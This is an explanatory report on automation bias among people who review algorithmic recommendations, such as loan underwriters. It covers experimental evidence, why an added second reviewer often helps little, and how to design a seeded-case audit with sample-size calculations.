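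In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) had psychology students classify mammograms or judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with help from an algorithm. The students knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time and received feedback on their own performance. They mostly ignored the algorithm when the task was easy and used it when the task was hard. In the dot task, the typical student was right about 95% of the time on the easy displays and 52% on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, a student would get about 74% right by deciding alone, 70% by always following the algorithm, and over 82% by following it only on the hard displays.

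An underwriter's files aren't labelled by difficulty, and she may not know which ones she judges badly. Feedback can also leave people overconfident. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which participants predicted students' honours from their grades with the help of a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. The researchers told some participants that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway, and scored lower than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback.

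Training aimed at reducing prejudice has even less support. Wilson and colleagues used an implicit association test and found only weak evidence that such training helps people resist a biased AI.

### Why a second reviewer often adds little

In Skitka's flight simulator, 48 pairs did no better than 48 people working alone, so adding a second reviewer, a natural response to missed errors, may not help. The researchers told both students in each pair to watch for events, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Similarly, a second reviewer in an office normally has her own files to finish.

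Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. In a study she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Two reviewers who sign the same claim may also make less effort if each assumes that the other read the records.

How much a second reviewer can add depends on how independent she is. Suppose the employer gives Reviewer B from the first section a colleague with the same habits, and either can override the model.

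| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations caught (of 100) | Right recommendations spoiled (of 900) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 9 | 931 |
| Second reviewer copies the first on 80% of files | 45 | 11 | 934 |
| Second reviewer decides independently | 64 | 18 | 946 |

A second reviewer who judges cases independently adds 15 correct decisions, while one who mostly copies the first reviewer adds only three for nearly the same salary. Even 15 is optimistic, because two people who see the same recommendation and the same forged payslip will often make the same mistake.

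Seeing the first decision can mislead a second reviewer even if she reasons sensibly. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, the first reviewer is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 87.5% of the time. A second reviewer who is right 80% of the time and disagrees with them should defer to them, because there is a 64% chance that they are right. But she can't tell from the signature whether the first reviewer read the file. If the first reviewer signed without reading it, the signature adds nothing to the model's recommendation, the chance falls to 37%, and she should keep her own answer.

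A second reviewer is less independent when the first reviewer is her manager. His signature is an authority cue, and if she thinks he is wrong, she also has to consider the consequences of saying so. For an independent check, the second reviewer should not see the first decision or who made it, should ideally judge the file before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and should not report to the first reviewer. An employer that can't afford this for every file could do it for a random sample.

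### Paperwork, penalties, caseloads, logs and feedback

An employer can remove the bias against overrides by requiring the same paperwork for agreeing, so that both choices take the same extra work. In the earlier example of equal blame with paperwork, this lowers the threshold from 60% back to 50%. To avoid doubling the writing, the employer could have the software pick one file in ten at random and require reasons only for those, whatever the reviewer decides.

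Requiring the same paperwork for agreeing and overriding does not correct unequal blame, such as the smaller bonuses for departing from an AI's advice in Kremer and colleagues' experiment. But an employer that removed all blame for overrides and kept it for agreement would overcorrect, because reviewers would then protect themselves by overriding recommendations that are probably right. A fairer rule would judge either decision by the evidence in the file instead of by how the loan turned out, and would protect reviewers whose decisions rest on that evidence.

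Neither change gives her time to find the evidence. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 21 files in a seven-hour day, so a manager who assigns her 40 makes it impossible to check them all properly. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. The article is commentary, not a test, but it fits the laboratory finding that people miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other tasks to do.

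Override logs are mainly a monitoring tool. A useful log records the recommendation, any label or endorsement on the screen, the final decision and the evidence behind it. Because errors of commission look like ordinary agreement, someone also needs to reread a random sample of the files on which reviewers agreed with the algorithm. Reviewer A agreed with the algorithm 953 times and was wrong in 80 of those cases, so a random sample of 200 of them would contain about 17 errors. Logging may discourage overrides if reviewers believe that managers read only the entries in which reviewers disagreed with the algorithm.

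Feedback on outcomes has a similar gap. An underwriter who hears about every default but never about the good applicants she turned away will learn to reject more people. When the Chinese lender began to give default rates more weight in its evaluations, some of its officers' overrides improved and others got worse. Rereading a sample of rejections gives reviewers at least some feedback on applicants they should have accepted.

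| Measure | Closest evidence | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Same paperwork for agreeing and overriding | Costello and colleagues' slider, which made departures easier and reduced late payments | Weak, because the slider changed more than paperwork |
| Protection from penalty | Kremer and colleagues' bonus experiment | Fair evidence of the problem, no test of the remedy |
| Manageable caseloads | Laboratory work on people with several tasks | Fair evidence of the problem, no test on reviewers |
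| Override logs | No test of whether they reduce errors | Needed for measurement, unproven as a remedy |
| Outcome feedback | Experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues | Moderate for students, mixed for loan officers |

### An audit with seeded cases

A lender doesn't have to rely on students to learn whether a label misleads its own underwriters, because it can randomly show or omit the label on seeded cases with wrong recommendations. It first has to decide how small an effect it wants to detect. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong recommendations without the label, and a rise to 50% would be serious enough to act on. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the 5% significance level, it needs approximately

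$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5\,]}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

decisions with the label and as many without it. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target.

This assumes that the decisions are independent, but one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other, because some people accept nearly everything. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between reviewers. If each reviewer makes $m$ decisions, the lender should multiply the required number of decisions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the lender needs about 755 decisions per arm, or 76 reviewers in all.

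That larger number is for a design in which each reviewer either always sees the label or never does. If the software instead shows the label on a random half of each reviewer's seeded files, the reviewer's general leniency affects both halves equally. About 390 decisions per arm, from 39 reviewers, may then be enough, unless the label affects some reviewers much more than others. However, reviewers may notice that the label comes and goes and wonder why. A lender with only 12 underwriters would have 120 decisions per arm and could reliably detect only a rise of about 18 points.

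The audit also needs seeded files with right recommendations, because the label may lead reviewers to accept more of them. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time. If reviewers accept wrong recommendations ten percentage points more often, they make one fewer correct decision per 100. Accepting right recommendations just 1.1 percentage points more often would offset that. If reviewers already accept 92% of right recommendations, reliably detecting that increase would take around 9,000 decisions per arm. An ordinary audit can therefore show that a label causes errors, but will rarely show whether it does more harm than good. If the label carries no information, the lender can simply remove it.

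The wrong recommendations used in the audit should contain errors that a careful reader can establish from the file, such as a misread income or a treatment denied even though the records meet every criterion. A past loan that defaulted is unsuitable, because approving it may have been a reasonable risk. Because the audit is limited to errors that can be established from the file, it provides less evidence about a reviewer's judgement of a borderline business plan.

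Seeded cases must never affect a real applicant. The lender should use invented files, or old ones with the identifying details changed, and label them where reviewers can't see the label. The software has to block everything that normally follows a decision: payments, rejection letters, enquiries to a credit bureau, and the use of the result to retrain the model. An employer should keep fictitious candidates from taking places on a real shortlist. The extra files take time to review, so the lender should reduce the ordinary caseload to match, or real applicants will wait longer and get a more hurried review.

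Reviewers should know that the audit includes files with wrong recommendations, but not which ones. The lender shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, because with only 20 decisions per reviewer, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way for someone who accepts half of the wrong recommendations. After the audit, the lender can show each reviewer the errors she missed. This may be the only time an underwriter learns that she has turned away a sound applicant.
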